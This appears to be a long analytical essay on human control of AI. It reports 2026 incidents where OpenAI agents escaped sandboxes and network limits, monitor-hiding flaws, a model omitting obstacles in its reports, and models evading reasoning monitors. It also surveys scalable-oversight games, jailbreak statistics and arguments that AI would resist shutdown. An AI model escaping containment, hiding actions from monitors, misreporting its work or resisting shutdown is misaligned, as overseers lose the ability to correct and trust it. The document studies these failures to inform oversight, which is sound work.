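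Two incidents in 2025 showed how much a few lines in a system prompt can change the behaviour of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February, users discovered that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and for several hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The company said this change was also unauthorised, and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

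The worst episode came in July, when new instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok was soon praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that the instructions had been active for 16 hours and that the underlying model had not caused the problem.

If xAI's account is right, a single employee was able to redirect a system with millions of users in February and again in May. Outsiders can't check this account, and a company has an interest in blaming an individual. But whoever could edit the prompt had short-term control of Grok, whether or not Musk or anyone else in charge had agreed to the change. The July episode is different because xAI's own instructions went wrong. The company presumably wanted a blunter chatbot, but an instruction to match the tone of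 other people's posts gave some control to whoever wrote the most extreme ones.

Users can also work around instructions with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI adds separate software that looks for misuse.

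Inaccurate instructions cause another kind of failure. In the Anthropic incidents, the system prompt told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. The company now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the prohibition still applies if the network is misconfigured.

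### Permissions and access

Owners can limit what a model is able to do even when they don't know what it will try to do. Developers usually run risky tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with few or no outside connections. Operators also decide what a model can access, on a smaller scale. A firm that gives an AI agent the password to its email account increases what the agent can do, and the developer may never hear about it. Owners can also restrict who can use a model. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities.

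Owners need to monitor a model as well as restrict its permissions, because it may find a gap in them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors.

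An agent that sends one request a second can send 1,800 requests before the thirty-minute deadline. Anthropic's newer detector for tests avoids this delay by blocking a suspicious action before it runs, ending the task and alerting a person. But the detector can only block actions it identifies as suspicious, and it will sometimes stop legitimate work.

In practice the response can be slower still. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions during a training run. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic stop failed and that staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI had set a limit of 30 minutes for serious alerts.

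Other weaknesses became public in October. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

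### Weights, computing power and recall

A company that holds the only copy of a model's weights can stop the model by shutting down its own computers, so it has good reason to guard the weights. Anthropic says it began a security drive in April 2026 in which it reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

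A company that holds the only copies of a model can recall it if it is faulty. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter its users excessively. Three days later the company began restoring the earlier version. Users did not have to install anything or agree to the change, because the model ran on OpenAI's servers.

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up this power. Anyone can download the weights, copy them and run the model on a machine the developer doesn't know about. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can take the weights off its website, release a corrected version and change the licence, but none of this alters the copies people already have. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards, which takes far less computing than the original training.

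In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta sent takedown requests, but by then copies were circulating widely.

Computing power still limits who can run an open model. The largest ones need expensive servers, so a cloud company could cut off a particular customer and a government could restrict chip exports. These measures affect where a copy runs but don't recall it, since the customer can move the file to another provider. Many people accept the loss of recall because outsiders can study an open model closely, and because no single company can change it or take it away from the people who rely on it.

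A closed developer's restraint is likely to matter only until open models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated a lag of about a year. The two estimates used different methods, so the true change may be smaller, and benchmark scores can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are in everyday use. The later estimate is also old for such a fast-moving field. If the lag were still three months, a closed developer that held back a dangerous ability for seven weeks would use up more than half of its lead.

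### Who can order a stop

Someone has to decide to use these means, and formal authority over a company may not be enough to enforce that decision. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and the staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

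If the employees had left, the board would have kept the weights but lost nearly everyone who knew how to train and run the models. So in practice the staff, and the investor willing to hire them, could block the board's decision. A law firm's review later concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so the episode didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. But it suggests that a board would struggle to do so if both the staff and the main investor objected.

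In 2026 OpenAI's executives themselves wanted to stop some of the company's work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and many Astra workloads stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

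Anthropic's pause was narrower. It suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of testing and most of the reinforcement learning. Some high-risk tasks stayed on hold until staff could review them by hand or install a better detector.

OpenAI's second pause was broader but shorter. It stopped the affected run on 20 September. On 25 September it announced a halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. During the pause, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of its research environments, and some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet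 access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts from 20 September, but the company-wide halt lasted about six days.

None of these pauses was a general shutdown. OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the same week it announced the September halt (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough to resume. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, welcomed the August pause and argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warns that there is no guarantee they will, partly because of market pressure. It also lists several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI.

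A company can also refuse to release a finished model. Gizmodo recounts that Anthropic said in April 2026 it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. In late September, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

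About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and to developers (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). According to the new model's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had given problems with honest reporting as one of its two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1. Without a comparison between the new model and the cancelled one, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem in those seven weeks or accepted a smaller version of it.

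### What governments can compel

Governments have some power to make owners act, though it varies greatly from place to place. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

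These powers are strongest after a model reaches the European market. The Act generally exempts research and testing before that point, so the Commission's authority to order a recall is much clearer than any authority to halt a training run like the one OpenAI stopped in September. A recall order also can't retrieve weights a developer has already published. Companies must meet their duties under the Act, but they can choose whether to follow the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how to meet them.

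In the United States, federal policy relies mainly on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These could help if the auditors are independent and publish their findings, but the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignored it would risk little more than embarrassment. A few days before the signing, Trump told reporters that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

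Some American states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't let officials switch off a model, but some members of Congress want a power of that kind. Lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

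### From current systems to superintelligence

The record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that owners can direct and stop current AI systems, but imperfectly. Many of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as a badly configured network or a reviewer who dismissed a correct warning. Companies can fix mistakes like these, so the failures don't show that more capable systems can't be controlled.

The successes don't show that the same means would work on superintelligence either. When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, staff could still end the run because an alert had reached them, they understood it, and the manual stop worked. A system far more capable than its overseers might prevent the alert, give them a convincing false explanation, or copy itself somewhere they couldn't reach. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning,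 which is a small sign of the first problem. But thezvi notes that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

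## Why speed and complexity weaken human control, and whether AI assistants can help

If an AI system works much faster than its overseers, it can do far more harm during a delay like the one before OpenAI's staff stopped their training run in September 2026. Aguirre illustrates the problem with a story about a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company.

### The slow chief executive

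Life feels normal to her, but each of her days lasts 50 company days, and each week lasts 350, almost a year. After a two-week holiday, she returns to a company that is nearly two years older. Even if everyone who works there is honest, likes her and wants her to stay in charge, her control loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, breaks down.

Sensing suffers because she can't read everything. A ten-page summary of every company week would give her about seven summaries a day, which is manageable, but a large and fast-growing company does so much in a week that her staff would have to leave most of it out. Whoever selects the contents therefore determines, perhaps without meaning to, what she will worry about.

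Decisions then pile up. If ten matters need her signature on each company day, 500 arrive during one of hers, and an eight-hour shift gives her less than a minute for each. If she spends an hour thinking about the hardest one, more than two company days pass. If she holds an order back for 12 hours to sleep on it, 25 days pass at the company before it arrives, and loyal employees must judge for themselves whether she would still want it.

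A fast AI system could wait for a human to make its decisions. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Aguirre imagines being a willing helper who runs a thousand times faster than his boss and has to invent a fusion reactor. If he asks whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100 and the boss takes one minute to reply, the helper experiences a wait of nearly 17 hours. Aguirre thinks he would probably make many such decisions himself. A system that always stops to ask is easier to oversee, but it runs at a human pace, so its owner gains little from its speed. For this reason he considers autonomy and control almost opposites.

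The delay matters most when mistakes get worse until someone deals with them. A problem that stays the same size can wait for the chief executive, but one that doubles every company week grows about 140-fold during one of her days. The computer in a car's engine times the ignition far faster than any driver could follow, but drivers keep control of the car because the computer does one narrow job the same way every time.

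A company can do things that its boss has never thought of, and so can a very general AI system. Aguirre compares people controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. *Keep the Future Human* concludes that no human institution, including companies and governments, could reliably control superintelligence.

### Complexity and Ashby's law

Ashby's theorem on requisite variety, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), quantifies how much a controller with few responses must leave uncontrolled. For example, suppose the weather cools a building to between 0 and 5 degrees below its target temperature, and the heater is either off or adds exactly 3 degrees. The table gives the final temperature relative to the target.

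| Cooling by the weather | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0 | +3 |
| 1 degree | −1 | +2 |
| 2 degrees | −2 | +1 |
| 3 degrees | −3 | 0 |
| 4 degrees | −4 | −1 |
| 5 degrees | −5 | −2 |

A sensible manager leaves the heater off in the three milder kinds of weather and turns it on in the three colder ones. The building then ends up at 0, −1 or −2. With six kinds of weather and only two heater settings, the manager cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below three.

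The general proof is a counting argument. Suppose the table has D rows, one for each kind of disturbance, and R columns, one for each response, and that no outcome appears twice in the same column. The controller sees which row has come up and picks a column. Suppose that by choosing well it limits the results to K different outcomes. Each of those outcomes appears at most once in each column, so together they fill at most K × R cells. The controller needs one of these cells in each of the D rows, so K × R must be at least D, and K must be at least D/R. With 1,000 kinds of disturbance and 10 responses, at least 100 different outcomes remain, however intelligent the controller is.

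Slowness greatly widens the gap between the number of possible situations and the number of available responses. If a company faces one of two kinds of trouble each day, 50 days can unfold in 2⁵⁰ ways, more than a quadrillion. A chief executive who gives one order in that time, chosen from ten options, has only ten possible responses to cover all of them.

The theorem assumes that different disturbances give different outcomes under any one response. A shutdown that always works violates this assumption, because the system ends up off whatever it was about to do. The "shut down" column then has the same entry in all 1,000 rows, and a controller with that single response can reduce 1,000 possibilities to one. Ashby's law therefore does not rule out an off-switch, though it also does not show that any real switch will always work.

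The theorem also covers only the number of outcomes, not how good or bad they are. The 100 that remain might all be acceptable, while in another case the only one left might be a disaster. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that superintelligence is uncontrollable has to show that some of the remaining outcomes are unacceptable.

Ashby later made a bolder claim with Roger Conant in a 1970 article, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must be a Model of that System*. If the title is literally true, people would need a model of a superintelligence to control it well, and they may never have one. Readers disagree about what the article proves. *Requisite Complexity*, by the physicist Crutchfield, reconnects it with modern information theory and nonlinear dynamics, and regards complex-systems research as a revival of Wiener's cybernetics. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*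 is much more critical. It criticizes misleading claims, says that the article never clearly states what it shows, and reports that a non-exhaustive search of control theory textbooks found no explanation.

The theorem is easy to misread, largely because its proof defines "model" so broadly. A regulator counts as a model of a system if each state of the system leads it to a definite response. A thermostat that always turns the heating on below 20°C meets this definition without understanding anything about buildings. Under this definition, the theorem shows that the simplest of the best possible controllers respond consistently, but not that controllers must understand what they control. It is therefore a poor basis for a case against controlling AI.

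### Goals, limits and gates

People seldom control something by following everything it does. The slow chief executive could set a yearly budget, forbid the company to make weapons, and leave the rest to her staff. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Aguirre for Clearer Thinking, gives an example closer to current AI. An agent with access to its owner's email and bank account is told to make money, and it does 20,000 things overnight. Checking each one for five seconds would take the owner nearly 28 hours. But a bank that refuses any payment above $100 enforces that limit without the owner checking anything.

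The spending limit works because an owner who cares only whether the agent stayed under it has to consider two outcomes instead of 20,000 actions. Very different actions now lead to the same outcome, so Ashby's condition fails again, but this time the failure helps the owner.

But limits only cover what someone thought of in advance. The bank's rule does not stop an agent from sending threatening emails. Aguirre objects in the interview that a system told to optimise one thing will use every means that nobody has blocked. Greenberg suggests that more capable systems might be easier to control because they would anticipate their owners' wishes. Aguirre agrees that they will understand those wishes better but sees less reason to think they will care about them.

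Another option is to make the system wait for permission before certain actions, without deciding the answer in advance. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, calls these requirements chokepoints. Examples are an approval that needs two people, or a physical key that software can't turn. Luuk's study, from November 2026, uses simulations to examine how much chokepoints would reduce the advantage of a more intelligent agent.

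The simulated agent explores 100 possible discoveries. Some raise its score and make others possible. The harder scenarios add nine useless ideas for every real one, and the agent has to test an idea to find out whether it works. A test takes one unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical setting, where it represents something like a laboratory experiment.

Intelligence in this model is a number, β, between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. A regular agent has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one has 0.9. If a fraction r of the ideas would help, the chance of picking a helpful one is

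β + (1 − β)r

because even a random pick succeeds a fraction r of the time. The superintelligent agent's advantage is the ratio of the two agents' chances. When every idea helps (r = 1), both always succeed and the ratio is 1. When one idea in twenty helps, the chances are 0.905 and 0.145, so the superintelligent agent is about 6.2 times as fast. As helpful ideas become rarer still, the ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, and it can never exceed that.

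Luuk ran each scenario 100 times and recorded how long the agents took to make all the gains within their reach. In the versions with gates, ten discoveries that many others depended on required authorisation. Because of this requirement, those ten took 20 times as long to test in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one.

| Setting | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Advantage |
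|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that gates slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, which is correct relative to how fast each agent would be without them. In absolute terms, the digital gates delay the regular agent more, by about 56 units of time compared with 41 for the superintelligent one. The superintelligent agent's relative advantage shrinks because 41 units is a long delay for an agent that would otherwise have finished in about 10. Even with the gates, it finishes almost three times as fast as the regular agent.

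The extra time helps people keep control more than the smaller ratio does, but how much it helps depends on how much real time a unit represents. If a digital test takes one second, the gates give people 41 seconds. If a physical test takes a week, they add nearly nine weeks to the roughly ten the agent already needs. Physical experiments slow everyone down. Even an agent that always picks the best idea needs 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. This delay is a fair objection to the speed argument about new weapons or materials, since a mind that thinks 50 times faster can't make a cell culture grow 50 times faster. The objection is weak for finance or software, and Luuk treats purely digital settings as the main exception.

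The ceiling of nine follows directly from the inputs, so it is less informative than it looks. On a scale that stops at 1, no agent can be more than ten times as good as one rated 0.1. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with one that picks almost entirely at random, the advantage in the digital setting was 77 times without gates and 18 times with them. The model also holds testing time fixed, though Luuk acknowledges that a very capable system might invent faster ways of testing.

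Most importantly, the simulation assumes that its gates cannot be bypassed. Luuk discusses the opposing view that every complex system has a flaw that gives access to its most critical functions, and that a superintelligence would find this flaw. If that were true, Luuk writes, safety through control would ultimately be futile and only alignment would remain. Luuk responds that it need not be true, because the agent would have to find the flaw, get what it needs to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Each step depends on how people have built the particular system, so a simulation that assumes perfect gates can't show how often real ones would hold.

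A simulated gate also does nothing except impose a wait. At a real gate, somebody has to say yes or no, and to decide sensibly they must understand what the system proposes and why, which the slow chief executive struggled to do.

### People with AI assistants

The chief executive might do better if she hired auditors who worked as fast as the company did. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a similar argument about AI in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They think the relevant contest is between people aided by short-horizon AI and AI that pursues long-term goals by itself, rather than between unaided people and advanced AI. Short-horizon systems do a bounded job, such as checking a contract or looking for a flaw in a program, and then stop, while people still set the strategy. If most of AI's superiority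 lies in bounded jobs, then people who use these systems share that advantage.

Barak and Edelman add that extra intelligence helps less with long-term plans, because the world is too unpredictable. A simple calculation supports this claim. If the error in a forecast doubles every month, starting with a measurement ten times as precise extends the forecast by only about 3.3 months. A long-horizon AI might therefore have little advantage in long-term planning, the one area where its opponents rely on human judgement.

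This argument weakens the claim that superhuman ability automatically means superhuman power, but it depends on people being able to combine their assistants' results quickly enough to act on them and having good reason to trust the assistants. The auditors improve the chief executive's sensing, and they can intervene quickly if she lets them halt a project. But she still reads at her own pace, so the auditors now decide what she sees. If they are wrong or dishonest, she is no better off than before. Control also depends on which systems companies choose to build. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Aguirre described autonomy as the property AI still mostly lacked and companies were trying very hard to add.

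Human-AI teams have had mixed results. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI working together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person usually made the results worse. The reviewers found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. These experiments measured accuracy, but a person might stay in a team to keep it working toward the right goal, even if that makes it less accurate. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a person with an AI assistant will outperform AI alone.

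### How far weaker overseers can reach

Researchers in scalable oversight try to make such assistance work. They develop methods for people, helped by weaker AI systems that they trust, to supervise stronger ones that they don't. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap between overseer and system grows. Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2014 article, also worked on the study.

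They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who wants to keep the other player in check, and a Houdini, who wants to thwart oversight. To compare players they use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two players' ratings at that game. Equal ratings give each player a 50 per cent chance. A Guard rated 200 points lower wins about 24 per cent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent.

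Skill at a particular game differs from general ability, so each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues suggest that the two ratings are linked in three stages. Below some level of general ability, a player is so weak at the game that small improvements in general ability don't help. Then skill rises in a straight line. Above a higher level it stops rising because there is nothing left to learn, as with perfect players of noughts and crosses. They checked this on a simple counting game with a known best strategy, and the models' results roughly followed the three stages.

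The slope of the middle stage strongly affects how often the Guard wins. Suppose both players are on the same rising line and the Houdini is 400 general points ahead. If each general point adds half a point of skill at the game, the Guard is effectively 200 points behind and wins 24 per cent of the time. If each general point adds two points, the Guard is 800 behind and wins about 1 per cent of the time. The two roles can also have different lines, in which case raising both players' general ability may favour either the Guard or the Houdini.

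A Guard could supervise a system only slightly stronger than itself, rather than a much stronger one. If that succeeds, the newly trusted system becomes the Guard for the next one, and so on up to the system that people ultimately want to control. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances for each step.

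The table applies their formula to a target system 400 general points above the first Guard, assuming that each general point adds one point of skill in both roles. The Guard's head start is its lead in game rating when the two players have equal general ability.

| Guard's head start | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
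| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% |

Without a head start, a chain of supervisors does worse than supervision in a single step, because each step is more likely to fail than succeed. With a head start of 400 points, two short steps work better than one long one, but three work slightly worse than two. So a chain can't create an advantage where there is none, but it helps when catching misbehaviour is easier than getting away with it. Engels and colleagues advise designers to look for tasks of this kind.

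They then had language models play four games against one another. In Debate, the Guard is a judge who decides which of two debaters is right. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player secretly working against them. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden fault, and in Wargames it tries to keep an AI contained in a role-play about a fictional company. They fitted a line to the results for each role, then estimated the chance of success at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps.

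| Game | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest score of the four games, but its 51.7 per cent is barely better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. A random player would almost never win the other three. In all four games, the estimates generally fall further as the gap widens. For comparison, under American safety policy a nuclear reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. An oversight method that failed nine times in ten, or even one time in ten, would be unacceptable for a system that could escape permanently.

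Some of the detailed results are more encouraging than the totals. In Debate and Wargames, the Guards improved with general ability while the Houdinis hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked, but their working programs were no better at getting past the Guard than those of weaker models. Over the range of models that Engels and colleagues tested, greater general ability did not always make a system better at deceiving its overseer.

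That range is the main limitation. The models date from early 2025 or before, and all were far below superintelligence, so applying the fitted lines to a superintelligence would mean extending them well past the last data point. The skill of either side might level off, or a new ability might appear that the lines don't predict. The percentages are themselves estimates from fitted lines. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the links are independent. In a real chain, a Guard that missed a problem might pass the same blind spot on to its successor.

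The Houdinis also played their part because a prompt told them to, and a model that training had made deceptive might do better or worse. Pretending to escape in a story also differs from escaping. The two debaters always argued against each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. But real overseers have options that the games leave out, such as running a suspicious system a thousand times in isolation before letting it act. The results suggest that we shouldn't assume oversight will keep up by itself, but the games are too far removed from real conditions to tell us the odds of controlling superintelligence.

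Later theoretical work has tried to improve the rules of debate. When an argument has many parts, a dishonest debater may be able to hide an error so well that finding it would take more computing power than anyone has. In June 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which one AI breaks a claim into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each one is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof holds only if the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates, and nobody knows how many real questions meet that condition.

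Companies are already using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, before the theory is settled. In OpenAI's monitoring system, weaker systems watch stronger ones and people provide the final oversight, which any such arrangement needs if humans are to stay in control.

### The person at the end of the chain

People make predictable mistakes when they judge a machine that usually knows more than they do. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who believes an AI system is generally reliable may look for reasons to accept its answer. Recchia and colleagues tested how badly this affects oversight.

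Their main experiment had 192 participants, who each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer alone, questioned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on three of the four questions each person saw. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

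Talking to the model raised the participants' accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent. Copying its answer every time would have given them 75 per cent, so their oversight made the result slightly worse than the model's answers alone.

The underlying counts help explain why. The model was wrong 192 times, once for each participant, and participants still reached the right answer in 72 of those cases. They also failed to settle on the right answer in about 100 cases where the model had it. The 72 overstate their skill as overseers, because in 20 of them the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it, and another 12 were due to causes such as slips, luck or prior knowledge. In the remaining 40 cases, about a fifth of the model's errors, people noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from information it gave.

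Participants who read arguments for both sides moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the planned tests showed no reliable overall benefit. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, participants saw long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. Checking made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Half of the participants also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims, but this gave no overall advantage.

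These were brief sessions with untrained people and old models, and professional reviewers with more time would probably do better. But Recchia and colleagues also found reason to doubt earlier, more hopeful results. A 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and others had reported that people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. In that study's data on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. That pattern fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and copying the model when you don't. This works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

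## Whether a more capable system would accept correction and shutdown

Even an overseer who spots every mistake needs a system that will stop or change when told to. Simple programs do this because they cannot consider alternatives. A system that can plan might consider disabling its off switch, and whether it does so depends largely on its goals.

### Why almost any goal can favour staying on

The standard argument that a capable system would resist shutdown uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) claimed that such a robot would resist attempts to turn it off unless its designers took special precautions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he explained that a robot can't play chess when it is off, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while adults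 at some of his lectures had stood up red-faced and screamed at him.

The argument doesn't require any fear of death. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose that delivering a cup of coffee is worth 1 to a robot, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of somebody switching it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.95. If it disables the switch, its expected value is 1, minus whatever value it loses by doing so. A robot that cares only about coffee will disable the switch whenever that loss is less than 0.05. It has a similar reason to resist reprogramming, since a robot reprogrammed to make tea won't deliver the coffee either.

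The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He held that certain intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. A system built to cure diseases and one built to trade shares might therefore both resist being shut down.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the conclusion. He argues that people wrongly attribute to intelligence the drives that evolution gave animals, and that a machine would have a drive for self-preservation only if someone built one in. The online magazine Inverse quotes a similar view, that AI in the next 25 years will be "a tool, not a being". In the same article, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, replies that a thermostat that learned to keep a home at the perfect temperature might estimate that it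 would do worse at this if switched off, and so prefer to stay on.

Omohundro and LeCun can agree that machines have no survival instinct, because Omohundro's argument requires only that a machine have a goal that shutdown would keep it from achieving. LeCun expects designers to give machines other objectives as well, including obedience to people, and to correct those objectives when they turn out badly. Omohundro also allowed for special precautions, so they differ on whether people can reliably build such precautions into a very capable system. That is mostly an engineering question, and the definition of intelligence does little to settle it.

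In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) identifies two gaps between Bostrom's thesis and the conclusion that AI could cause a catastrophe. First, staying on may help with one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Second, an agent that resists shutdown in ordinary situations would not necessarily resist when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would ruin many of its goals too.

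In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved a theorem about whether a trained system would avoid shutdown in a situation unlike anything in its training. They assumed that the system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Take a goal that favours shutdown, and swap the value of being off with the value of a state the system could keep returning to. If the system cares enough about the distant future, the new goal favours staying on. Both goals fit the training equally well, so the chance of shutdown is at most 50%, and it becomes very small if there are many such states.

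Thorstad objects that training also shapes behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal one, and language models also apply what they have learned to new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and others, arguing that we can infer little about how an agent will behave from what most rearrangements of its values would favour. These objections are persuasive against using the theorems as forecasts, but the theorems still give developers a good reason to include shutdown requests in training, so that less depends on how a model generalises.

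### The off-switch game

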